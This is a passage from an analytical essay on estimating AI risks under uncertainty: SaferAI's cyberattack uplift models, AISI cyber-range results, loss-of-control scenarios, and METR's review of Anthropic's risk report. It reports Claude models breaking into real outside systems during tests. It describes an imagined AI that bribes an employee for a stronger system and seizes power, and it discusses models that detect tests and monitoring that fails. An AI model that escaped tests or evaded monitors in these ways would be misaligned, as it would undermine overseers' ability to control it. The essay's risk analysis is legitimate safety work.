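| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Highly skilled groups | Rise |
| Espionage | The most capable states | Fall |

Expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and rose significantly further with the hypothetical model. None of the four factors explained most of the rise across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The large rise in phishing was attributed to AI's ability to write personalized emails and collect information about their recipients. Neither benchmark tests those skills, so the largest effect in the table has one of the weakest links to the indicators behind it.

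### Nine experts and a simulated panel

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They considered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. SaferAI asked them questions like how many groups would attempt this kind of attack if a model could solve a particular puzzle but nothing harder. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates, one for each combination of ten factors and five difficulty levels. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again.

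The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the chance that a step would succeed. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But disagreement about the quantities also grew as the puzzles got harder, while disagreement about the probabilities stayed about the same. They probably had no clear idea how many new criminals a very capable model would attract.

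One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. In the simulation of total damage, a small number of very high outcomes pulled up the mean, so the "expected" damage was higher than more than three quarters of the simulated outcomes.

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulating five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which both panels estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. If two factors were each 70% too low, the total would be about eleven times too low. The human estimates of the rise in damage were much larger than the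 model's, in places by more than a factor of ten.

The two falls in the table may not be real. The language model did argue that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But it also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, and that alone can lower an average. The simulation turns each estimate of a quantity into a curve with the mean

$$\frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{most likely} + \text{highest}}{6}$$

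Suppose (with invented figures) that the baseline ransom is most likely $1 million but could be anything from $0.2 million to $20 million, with a mean of about $4 million. If the estimator keeps the same most likely value but narrows the range to $0.5 million to $3 million, the mean drops by more than two thirds, to $1.25 million, though nobody has given a reason why criminals would collect less.

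Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which attacks to prepare for first. That seems right for the ransomware scenario, where people and the language model at least agreed on the direction of the change. It is less clear for the other scenarios, because even the direction needs checking if changing the width of a range can turn a rise into a fall.

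### How errors multiply

A made-up scenario shows why the totals are so much less certain than the factors.

| | Without AI | Multiplied by | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of success | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Damage per success | $1m | 1.2 | $1.2m |
| **Expected yearly damage** | **$10m** | **5.4** | **$54m** |

None of the four changes is dramatic, yet together they multiply the damage more than fivefold. Errors multiply in the same way. Suppose that each of the four multipliers could be too high or too low by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some will be too high while others are too low, and they will partly cancel. Independent errors add up as the square root of the sum of their squares, here on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply, so the total could be off by a factor of

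$$2^{\sqrt{1^2+1^2+1^2+1^2}} = 2^2 = 4$$

The range is then about $13.5 million to $216 million. Although wide, it lies entirely above the $10 million baseline, so the analyst can still say that AI increases expected damage.

If all four errors go in the same direction, the total could be off by a factor of 2⁴ = 16, which gives a range from $3.4 million to $864 million. The baseline now lies inside the range, so the analyst cannot say whether AI raises the damage.

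The second case may be closer to the truth. If AI turns out to be more useful to criminals than the experts thought, there will probably be more criminals, each making more attempts and succeeding more often. SaferAI's simulation allows for some of this by drawing all the factors from one expert at a time, so the high guesses of someone who expects a lot from AI stay together. But it cannot correct an error that all nine experts share.

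Averages are also a poor guide when a few attacks do most of the damage. Suppose that 99 of every 100 successful attacks cost $100,000 each and the other costs about $90 million. The average is still $1 million. The baseline has ten successful attacks a year, so about nine years in ten pass without one of these $90 million attacks, and the damage in each of those years is $1 million instead of the expected $10 million. Someone with five years of records would have a 60% chance of seeing no such attack, and would then estimate the expected damage at a tenth of its true value. With AI, there are 45 successful attacks a year, and a $90 million attack occurs in roughly one year out of three. Murray and colleagues expect damage per attack to have such a long tail, and suggest estimating it separately. They add that a decision-maker may prefer to know the probability that damage will exceed a certain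 amount.

### What the models of 2026 did to a test network

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people or AI models can carry out attacks without hurting anyone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses ranges to measure how well models attack without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts.

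Eight months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a much harder range. Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberate way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to take control of the research department's Windows systems. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours were presumably its best time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives its median as 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

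Twelve successes in 12 runs are good evidence about this network. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 74% to 100%, and AISI could narrow it with more runs for a few thousand dollars. A claim about how often GPT-6.2 Astra takes over Zero Energy therefore belongs under risk.

The chance that the same model would take over a real company's network could be lower or higher. Zorz lists the main differences. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range's machines had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems responded to alarms. One standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Most companies also rely on cloud services, which Zero Energy did not have. But better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide might have made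 the models more dangerous. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which SaferAI's formula needs.

Separate tests suggest a large but less abrupt improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite". The jump from never to always succeeding on Zero Energy may partly reflect the attack's many steps, since modest gains at each step can turn near-certain failure of the whole attack into near-certain success.

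SaferAI asked its experts to assume that a model that can solve one puzzle can solve all the easier ones too. Irregular's figures cast doubt on that assumption, because GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that models may not pass tasks in the expected order. If they don't, a benchmark score is weaker evidence of which step of a real attack a model can help with.

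The speed of the change surprised AISI, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Before the test, OpenAI had said it could not rule out its highest danger rating, "Critical", for Astra. Some of the reasoning behind SaferAI's 2025 estimates now looks out of date. In the scenario about large infrastructure sites, for example, the simulated experts repeatedly argued that current AI could not give meaningful help with sophisticated attacks. But the Astra models did their own security research on Zero Energy and built or repaired their own tools.

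### What attackers have done so far

A hacking ability adds to expected damage only if someone uses it. In *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index* (September 2026), the security analyst Adrian Sanabria argued that most criminals had little reason to use AI to discover new flaws, because they want easy money and flaws that have been public for years still provide it. He had seen good evidence of AI in phishing and in parts of some attacks, but no increase in the use of "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. He expected criminals to adopt AI quickly once it could do the whole job for them.

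At the start of November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that old weaknesses could now be found and exploited on a scale that was once unimaginable (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The number of known flaws was rising fast, and Linux developers had fixed more than a thousand in one month. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used such flaws.

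Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers combined automated hacking tools, which security testers had developed for legitimate use, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were fast, cheap and persistent. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

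The two November statements are compatible. The first compared the number of flaws discovered with the number exploited, and the second described how attackers work. A criminal can use AI to try a ten-year-old flaw on thousands of companies without adding to the list of exploited flaws. So a stable count of exploited flaws would be weak evidence that AI is making no difference.

The cheap, tireless software that the NCSC describes should mainly increase the number of attempts, and perhaps the number of attackers. Yet in SaferAI's models, the number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for a rise in expected damage. The simulated experts predicted that fear of the police and a lack of infrastructure would limit attempts. The prices on Zero Energy suggest that they may have underestimated the effect of cost. If an attempt costs $168, an attacker who succeeds once in a thousand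 times breaks even with an average gain of $168,000 per success. This leaves out the attacker's other costs and the risk of prison, but a human team that needed weeks for each attempt could not operate at such odds.

Martin gives no number for the "marked rise", and AI-assisted attacks may be hard to count. The NCSC notes that current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but that later ones may be quieter. If so, the recorded number of attacks could fall while the real number rises.

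### Whether past frequencies still predict

Past frequency is a good guide to the future only while the process behind it stays roughly the same, as it does for road accidents in a city. Cybercrime has never met this condition very well. Murray and colleagues point out that ransom payments can vary greatly from year to year, that attackers rarely publish their failures and that victims often hide attacks. Different sources also give very different values for the same statistic. Even a large number of recorded attacks does not help much if nobody knows how many were attempted.

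AI has made the process even less stable. AISI measures a model's "time horizon" on hacking tasks, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured in hours of work for a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. This raises the implied growth from about 2.8 times a year to about 5.9 times. At the faster rate, time horizons would have grown eightfold from October 2025, the date of SaferAI's simulations, to December 2026, and newer models have already exceeded this trend.

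Damage will not necessarily grow eightfold too, because completing longer tasks does not always cause larger losses, and many criminals do not use the best models. Criminals who rely on open models, which anyone can download, are some months behind, though AISI found that the gap had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured in 2025. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the latest jumps in ability. If they do, defenders can use the results from its test ranges to see a few months ahead what abilities ordinary criminals will have.

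Defenders use AI too, but SaferAI left their response out of its models, reasoning that attackers would probably adopt the technology sooner. This seems reasonable for the next few months but doubtful over several years, because fixed flaws stay fixed and attackers have to keep finding others. The thousand repairs to Linux in one month suggest that the supply of old flaws could shrink quickly, at least in software that people keep up to date. Nobody has good data on whether attackers' earlier adoption or defenders' repairs will have the larger effect.

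The kinds of attack have changed much less than their speed. According to the NCSC's annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. If the records are good, a forecast of next month's ransomware attacks on small companies based on last month's may therefore still come close to risk in the strict sense. A claim that AI will multiply the yearly damage by five belongs under uncertainty. People agree on what a ransomware attack is, but the multiplier is based on the judgement of nine experts and a language model, and no one has tested it against later losses.

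Better evidence could move that claim towards risk. The most useful evidence would be monthly counts of both attempts and successes, defined the same way each time, so that analysts could check a forecast before the models behind it went out of date. Researchers could also test hackers with and without AI, as Active Site did with biology novices. These trials would be easier to run on a test network than in a virology laboratory, and they would directly measure AI's effect on the chance of success. Murray and colleagues would welcome such trials, but note that they are expensive and that nobody can recruit a state's best hackers to attack an espionage target. Trials also would not measure how many people decide to become criminals, which is the kind of quantity the experts disagreed about most.

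SaferAI expresses all harm in dollars for simplicity, but an attack on a hospital or a water supply can kill people, and stolen state secrets have no market price. Even if better counts led two analysts to agree on the number of attacks, they could weigh these harms differently and rank the nine scenarios in a different order. The damage estimates therefore also involve some ambiguity.

The formula also needs a baseline to multiply. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers who attack the control systems of a uranium plant. There have been effectively no such attacks, and zero multiplied by any uplift is still zero, so the analyst has to invent an absolute number instead of adjusting a known one. This is still uncertainty, because someone has described the attack. An entirely new kind of attack would not be on the list of scenarios, and Murray and colleagues accept that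 their method cannot deal with it. The formula has no place for a model that breaks into a real company's systems during a test either, since its first factor counts people who have decided to attack.

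## Loss of control and decisions without an agreed probability

Loss of control may involve no attacker, and there are no past disasters whose frequency an analyst could use as a starting estimate. But researchers have described in some detail how such a disaster might happen, so most of the hazard belongs under uncertainty in Stirling's strict sense. Companies still have to decide whether to build the next model, and governments have to decide whether to allow it.

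### Outcomes that people can already describe

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify outcomes in which AI leads to omnicide, the death of all or almost all humans. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley. Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician in Toronto who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety.

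They first ask whether anyone meant to kill and, if so, who: a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI system itself. An event that fits several categories goes into the first one it matches. An event counts as intentional even if only some of the deaths were intended, such as when a government wants to kill only its enemies but nearly everyone dies. This is much as the law treats a murderer who also kills bystanders.

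The table summarises the story that Critch and Tsimerman wrote for each category. The last column is a judgement about whether the story involves loss of control.

| Who intends to kill | Story | Do AI systems escape their operators' control? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and take over work and politics. Solar panels replace farmland, and people starve. | Gradually. People hand over power legally and cannot get it back. |
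| States | Governments program "red lines" into huge drone fleets, and automatic counterattacks escalate into world war. | Partly. The drones follow their rules, but leaders struggle to stop them. |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a disease and keeps the vaccine for its staff. | No |
| Individuals | People who want humanity to die rehearse the attack with AI in a simulated world until it works. | No |
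| AI | A social media AI bribes an employee for a copy of a stronger system, and the two take over. Later they use people as raw material. | Yes |

Loss of control and extinction can therefore each happen without the other. Terrorists could kill everyone with an AI that obeyed them perfectly, and humans could lose control and survive, at least for a time. In the AI story, the survivors of the war live pleasant, entertaining lives under their new rulers until the machine economy can run without them.

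The five categories cover every possible case only because any omnicide is either intended or not. "Unintentional" includes every accident that nobody has thought of, so a classification can be complete even when we are ignorant of much of what it covers. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates to focus on more abrupt events.

The classification does help answer the common objection that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us all. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Timothy Gowers recalls that this was his main argument in January 2025. He now regards his arguments from that time as the kind that come to mind first and already have well-known replies. One reply is that in four of the five categories, no deaths result from an AI wanting to kill people, though the objection may still be a good one against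 the fifth.

### Why the probabilities have no sound basis

Many people assign a probability to these outcomes, and Gowers notes that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme view. He says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. In Stirling's matrix, the classification depends on whether a frequency or a tested model supports the number.

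AI has never caused human extinction, so the probability can't be estimated from past frequency. The clean record is not very reassuring either, because people could never observe any other record. Smaller incidents do occur. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models, told that they were in a simulation, broke into real outside systems. Engineers can sometimes estimate the rate of a rare accident from near misses. If a power station loses one of its two backup generators, the operator knows roughly how often the other one fails and can work out how close the station came to a blackout. Nobody has a comparable list of the barriers between a break-in during a test and an AI that people can't shut down, or a failure rate for each barrier.

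In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) studied what decision-makers need to understand before they deploy an AI system. They tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI to write its code, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They found that a safety argument can rest on direct measurements of the system when uncertainty is low, but may have to rest on structural and theoretical arguments when uncertainty is very high.

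The book argues that because developers train AI systems instead of designing them line by line, a system may acquire goals that nobody chose. In this account, a system much more intelligent than people would pursue those goals effectively. Humans would be in its way or made of something it could use, and they would lose the resulting conflict. Critics dispute every step. They argue that training may produce systems that are helpful enough, that progress may be gradual enough for people to correct mistakes, and that a clever system may still need factories, electricity and human cooperation.

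Suppose someone reduces the argument for loss of control to three steps and gives each a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. The conclusion then has a probability of about 73%. A critic who gives each step 30% gets less than 3%. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and no experiment has yet tested the last step. The calculation is still useful because it shows them where they disagree, even if nobody should believe the answer.

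Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities for their stories, and it would be hard to derive any. Each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true. In the AI story, a robot delivers a bag of cash to an impressionable employee. The chance of that exact event is close to zero, but a system could escape in countless other ways, so escape in general could be much more probable than this story. Readers therefore learn very little about the probability of escape from whether they find the bag of cash silly or convincing.

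Formal standards are not much help either. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier AI and cover narrow, single-purpose systems. These standards draw on ISO/IEC Guide 51, an older safety guide that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Anyone applying that definition to loss of control must supply a probability, even if none is available.

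In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works on evaluations at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, thinks it is hard to confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI even over the next few months. This is because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve AI will suddenly produce something able to overpower states. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which are supposed to show whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on the benchmarks.

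Her worry about sudden progress is credible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

### What ten thousand clean tests can show

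Suppose that a developer gives a model 10,000 tasks in which it could deceive its supervisors or get around its restrictions, and it never does. If the true chance of failure on each run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The developer can ask how large *p* could be before a clean record became surprising. Setting the chance of a clean record at 5% gives

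$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, 10,000 runs without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/10,000, or 0.03% per run, with 95% confidence. The true rate may well be zero. But a popular model might do a billion runs, and the test cannot exclude a failure rate of 0.03%, which would mean 300,000 failures.

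The developer would need about three billion runs without a failure to lower the ceiling to one failure in a billion. Barrett and colleagues describe moving from everyday reliability to that of aviation as a massive increase in the rigour and evidence required. Aircraft makers can reach that standard without flying test planes for a billion hours because they know how the parts of an aircraft fail and can combine that knowledge with tests of each part. AI developers understand much less about why their models fail, and they replace a model within months, after which some of the old evidence no longer applies.

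The bound also depends on the tests being a fair sample of real use. People give models longer tasks than the testers did, with access to real money and real computers, and some users try to make the model misbehave. Models may also behave differently in tests that they can distinguish from real use. If either problem is serious, the real failure rate could be far above 0.03%, and nobody could tell from the calculation.

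The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful. A million copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so a news event or software update that triggers a failure in one copy could trigger it in many others at the same time. For most purposes, 300,000 simultaneous mistakes are more dangerous than 300,000 separate mistakes spread over a year.

Barrett and colleagues call simplifications of this kind "felicitous falsehoods", a term they take from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Such idealisations are not strictly true but may be true enough for the decision at hand. The assumption that test runs resemble real ones may be true enough for deciding whether a model can answer a shop's emails, but this is much less likely for deciding whether it can run a company's security unsupervised.

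Even knowing the failure rate exactly would not give the probability of catastrophe, because nearly all failures do little harm. If one failure in a million led to disaster, 300,000 failures would carry about a one in four chance of at least one disaster. If one in a billion did, the chance would be about 0.03%. Testing can reduce the number of failures an analyst has to allow for, but it can't show how often a failure leads to disaster unless the tests themselves include disasters.

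### Anthropic's "low" and METR's review

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic tries to argue the whole case in public. The report deals mainly with two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. According to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" in its previous report to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. Misalignment here means that a model has aims or tendencies its developer did not intend.

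Anthropic built the argument from eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to be very good at doing harmful things covertly.
2. The expected harm from the misalignment it already knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without anyone knowing is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
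6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent it even if misalignment is pervasive and unknown.
7. The company has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. The risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

This structure is sensible because a critic can dispute one claim without rejecting the rest. But words like "very unlikely" are hard to combine. Suppose "very unlikely" in claim 3 means a 5% chance of pervasive misalignment, and safeguards that are "somewhat likely" to work fail 40% of the time. The chance of a badly misaligned model getting past the safeguards is then 2%, before allowing for any limits on what it could do. If "very unlikely" means 0.1%, which is also a reasonable reading, the chance is 0.04%, fifty times lower.

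Much depends on Claim 3, which Anthropic supports with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they could make a strong case if they are independent. If each independently cut the odds of misalignment to a third, all four would cut them by a factor of 81. If all four relied on the same mistaken assumption, for instance that researchers would recognise a misaligned model, the true reduction might be closer to a factor of three, or there might be none.

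Anthropic acknowledges several ways it might be wrong. Its models might have stronger covert abilities, or detect tests more often, than it believes. Dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow, and some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The company also published Claude's own review of the assessment. Such a review could be a good way to catch errors, but it can only be weak evidence of whether Claude is trustworthy.

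METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared in October. The reviewers call it relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of the company's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

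Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they believed this mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

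The reviewers' reason for agreeing matters more than their agreement, because a reassurance based on a model's limited ability has to be reassessed for every new model. Similarly, parents who leave a baby in a room with an unlocked window because the baby can't reach the latch have to check again every few weeks. If the alignment training had convinced Jurkovic and colleagues, their conclusion might have carried over to more capable models trained in the same way.

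METR had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in May, when it reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about AI automating research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models was very low, but thought that the report did not establish it. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed partly because of later tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. Stirling's advice about missing evidence applies to the second reason, because a company that had automated its research might have strong commercial reasons to keep quiet.

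The reviewers and the company can therefore agree on a rating of "low" without a shared method for reaching it. Cotra complains that company claims are too general for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and that it is premature to talk about auditing them. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy what works, outside scientists who don't profit from speed could join the argument, and readers could judge whether an evaluator had been competent or just friendly to the company. But companies will want to protect trade secrets. When Cotra worked on an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, METR published its methods but not its prompts or code.

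Such evidence could move parts of the problem into the category of risk. A company could plant a thousand acts of sabotage in its own systems and count how many its monitors catch, which would give a measured detection rate for those kinds of sabotage. The company could not learn from this test how often a future model would attempt sabotage unprompted. The claim that Anthropic's models of July 2026 would not cause a catastrophe belongs under uncertainty, with fairly good evidence in its favour. The claim that AI will not cause human extinction this century has much less evidence behind it. It also belongs under uncertainty for the known routes to extinction, and under ignorance for routes nobody has described.

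### Choosing without a probability

Expected values can sometimes be used without knowing how likely a disaster is. Gowers argues that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the effort would surely be worthwhile, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. The result is the same whether the probability falls from 30% to 29.9% or from 1% to 0.9%. But the calculation depends on the size of the reduction, which is no easier to measure than the original probability. If the true reduction is a thousand times smaller, the expected saving is about eight thousand lives, and it could be negative if safety research accidentally helps companies build dangerous systems sooner.

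An invented example shows how Stirling's methods for strict uncertainty work. A company can proceed with a powerful new model now or delay it while researchers work on control. The model will be either easy or hard to control, and nobody knows which. The costs are in arbitrary units.

| | Cost if control is easy | Cost if control is hard | Worst cost | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proceed** | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
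| **Delay** | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

If *p* is the probability that control is hard, proceeding has an expected cost of 100*p* and delay has an expected cost of 10(1 − *p*) + 20*p*. The two are equal when

$$100p = 10 + 10p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1}{9} \approx 11\%$$

Below one in nine, proceeding is cheaper on average, and above it delay is cheaper.

Now suppose that the company's advisers can agree only that *p* lies between 1% and 20%. Interval analysis compares the options at both ends of that range. At 1%, proceeding costs 1 and delay costs 10.1. At 20%, proceeding costs 20 and delay costs 12. The better choice differs between the two ends, so the range alone doesn't determine what the company should do. The advisers need only a good reason to think that *p* is above or below 11%. They don't have to agree on whether it is 2% or 4%, because proceeding costs less at either value.

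An analyst can also use scenarios, describing several futures and asking how each option would turn out in them, rather than varying a number. Critch and Tsimerman's stories could be used this way even though they have no probabilities attached. Time for research on control might prevent the takeover by a social media AI, but it would do little about terrorists whose AI obeys them. A pause by one company would not stop two governments from automating their armies. Supporters of a policy should know before they adopt it if it helps in only one story out of five.

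Maximin, short for maximising the minimum payoff, is the best-known rule for choosing without probabilities. Someone who follows it chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of proceeding is a loss of 100 and the worst outcome of delay is a loss of 20, so they will delay.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares each result with the best the company could have done in the same circumstances. If control is easy, a company that delayed has lost 10 unnecessarily, so its regret is 10. If control is hard, a company that proceeded has lost 100 when it could have lost 20, so its regret is 80. Under this rule, the company chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is again delay.

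The agreement between the rules depends heavily on the bottom row of the table. Suppose that when one company delays, a less careful rival builds the model first. If control is hard, the loss from delaying might then be 120, because the disaster happens anyway, with the less careful rival in charge. With these numbers, proceeding has the smaller loss whether control is easy (0 against 10) or hard (100 against 120). It is therefore the better choice under maximin, under minimax regret and at every value of *p*, even for someone certain that control is hard.

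A real company would not know what its rival would do, so it would face three possibilities: control is easy, control is hard and the rival waits, or control is hard and the rival goes ahead. The losses in these three cases are 0, 100 and 100 for proceeding, and 10, 20 and 120 for delay. The two rules now give different answers. Maximin favours proceeding because its worst loss is lower (100 against 120), while minimax regret favours delay because its greatest regret is lower (20 against 80).

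The disagreement over whether to slow down may depend less on the difficulty of control than it seems. Two people who both think control is probably hard can reach opposite conclusions because one expects rivals to wait and the other doesn't. A treaty that bound the rivals would remove the 120 from the table, even if no one had learned anything new about AI.

### Sunstein on planning for the worst

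The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews new regulations, argued in a 2020 article that maximin is usually a terrible rule for regulators because it tends to make people worse off. The economist John Harsanyi had made the same complaint in the 1970s. He pointed out that a person who always avoided the worst possible outcome could never cross a road, because a car might hit them, and would have to take a miserable job nearby over an excellent one that required a flight.

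But traffic accidents have known frequencies, and Sunstein allows that maximin becomes more attractive when frequencies are unknown. He describes several circumstances in which a regulator might reasonably want to eliminate the worst case. In some, ordinary cost–benefit analysis already supports doing so, because the worst case is fairly likely or so bad that even a tiny probability justifies the expense. Another is a "fat tail", where extreme outcomes are more common than under a bell curve. The last is uncertainty in Knight's sense, which fits loss of control best.

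Even then, Sunstein sees a difficulty when avoiding the worst case is very expensive or means giving up something wonderful. He uses the term "miracles" for unlikely or unpredictable benefits that mirror the catastrophes. In the original table, suppose that proceeding would gain 100 if control is easy, perhaps by curing many diseases, and that delay would lose this gain for good. Maximin still favours delay, and would even if the gain were a million, because it depends only on the worst outcomes. Minimax regret now favours proceeding, since the possible regret from delay has risen to 110. This result depends heavily on the loss being permanent. If the cures arrive three years later instead, the loss is much smaller, except for the people who die in those three years.

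Precautions can also have worst cases. For example, a delay might leave the world without an AI that could have stopped an engineered pandemic. Sunstein has long argued against strong versions of the precautionary principle because, for this reason, they can forbid both an action and the failure to take it. If each option could conceivably end in extinction, their worst outcomes are equally bad and maximin gives no reason to choose between them. Its supporters can reply that only realistic worst cases should count. This seems right, but deciding which cases are realistic still requires a rough judgement of probability.

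Another objection to maximin is that it wastes information. Suppose that in the hard case delay costs 70 instead of 20. The break-even probability rises to 25%, so proceeding has a lower expected cost throughout the advisers' range of 1% to 20%. Maximin and minimax regret both still favour delay. One compromise, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalised in 1989, is to compare the worst *expected* cost of each option within the range. With the original table, this is 20 for proceeding and 12 for delay, so the company delays. With the higher cost of delay, it is 20 for proceeding and 22 for delay, so the company proceeds. The compromise seems better than either rule when the advisers have real reasons for their range. But if they had chosen 30% as the upper end, the company would delay even at the higher cost, because the worst expected cost would be 30 for proceeding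 and 28 for delay.

Minimax regret has its own weakness, which is that adding an option nobody takes can change the choice between the others. If the original table also included racing ahead with no safety work, which gains 80 if control is easy and costs 200 if it is hard, the greatest regret would be 180 for racing, 80 for proceeding and 90 for delay. The rule would then favour proceeding instead of delay, although the costs of both are unchanged. An executive who wanted to proceed could therefore get that result by adding a reckless plan to the list of options.

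Many economists doubt that strict uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that people can always bet, and that their bets reveal the probabilities they assign. On this view, a company that delays shows that it believes *p* is above one in nine. Sunstein answers that an observer could infer probabilities from the choices of horses and elephants in the same way, but this wouldn't show that the animals had any sound basis for them. That is a good reply about what the company knows, but a company that delays is still acting as if *p* were above one in nine, and its critics are entitled to ask why.

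The decision in the table is also final, though real decisions seldom are. A company that delays can still proceed next year, but it can never take back a model's weights once it has released them. Sunstein has argued that keeping such choices open while people learn more is often worth a sacrifice. How large a sacrifice depends on how people use the time. If nobody learns anything about control during a year's delay, the company will have borne the losses from waiting and will face the same table again.

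## Harms whose meaning is disputed

People disagree about how bad many effects of AI are. They may accept the same figures and still dispute whether anything harmful has happened, which Stirling calls ambiguity. Unlike most real decision-makers, the company that had to choose between proceeding and delay did not face this problem, because its advisers agreed on how bad each outcome would be.

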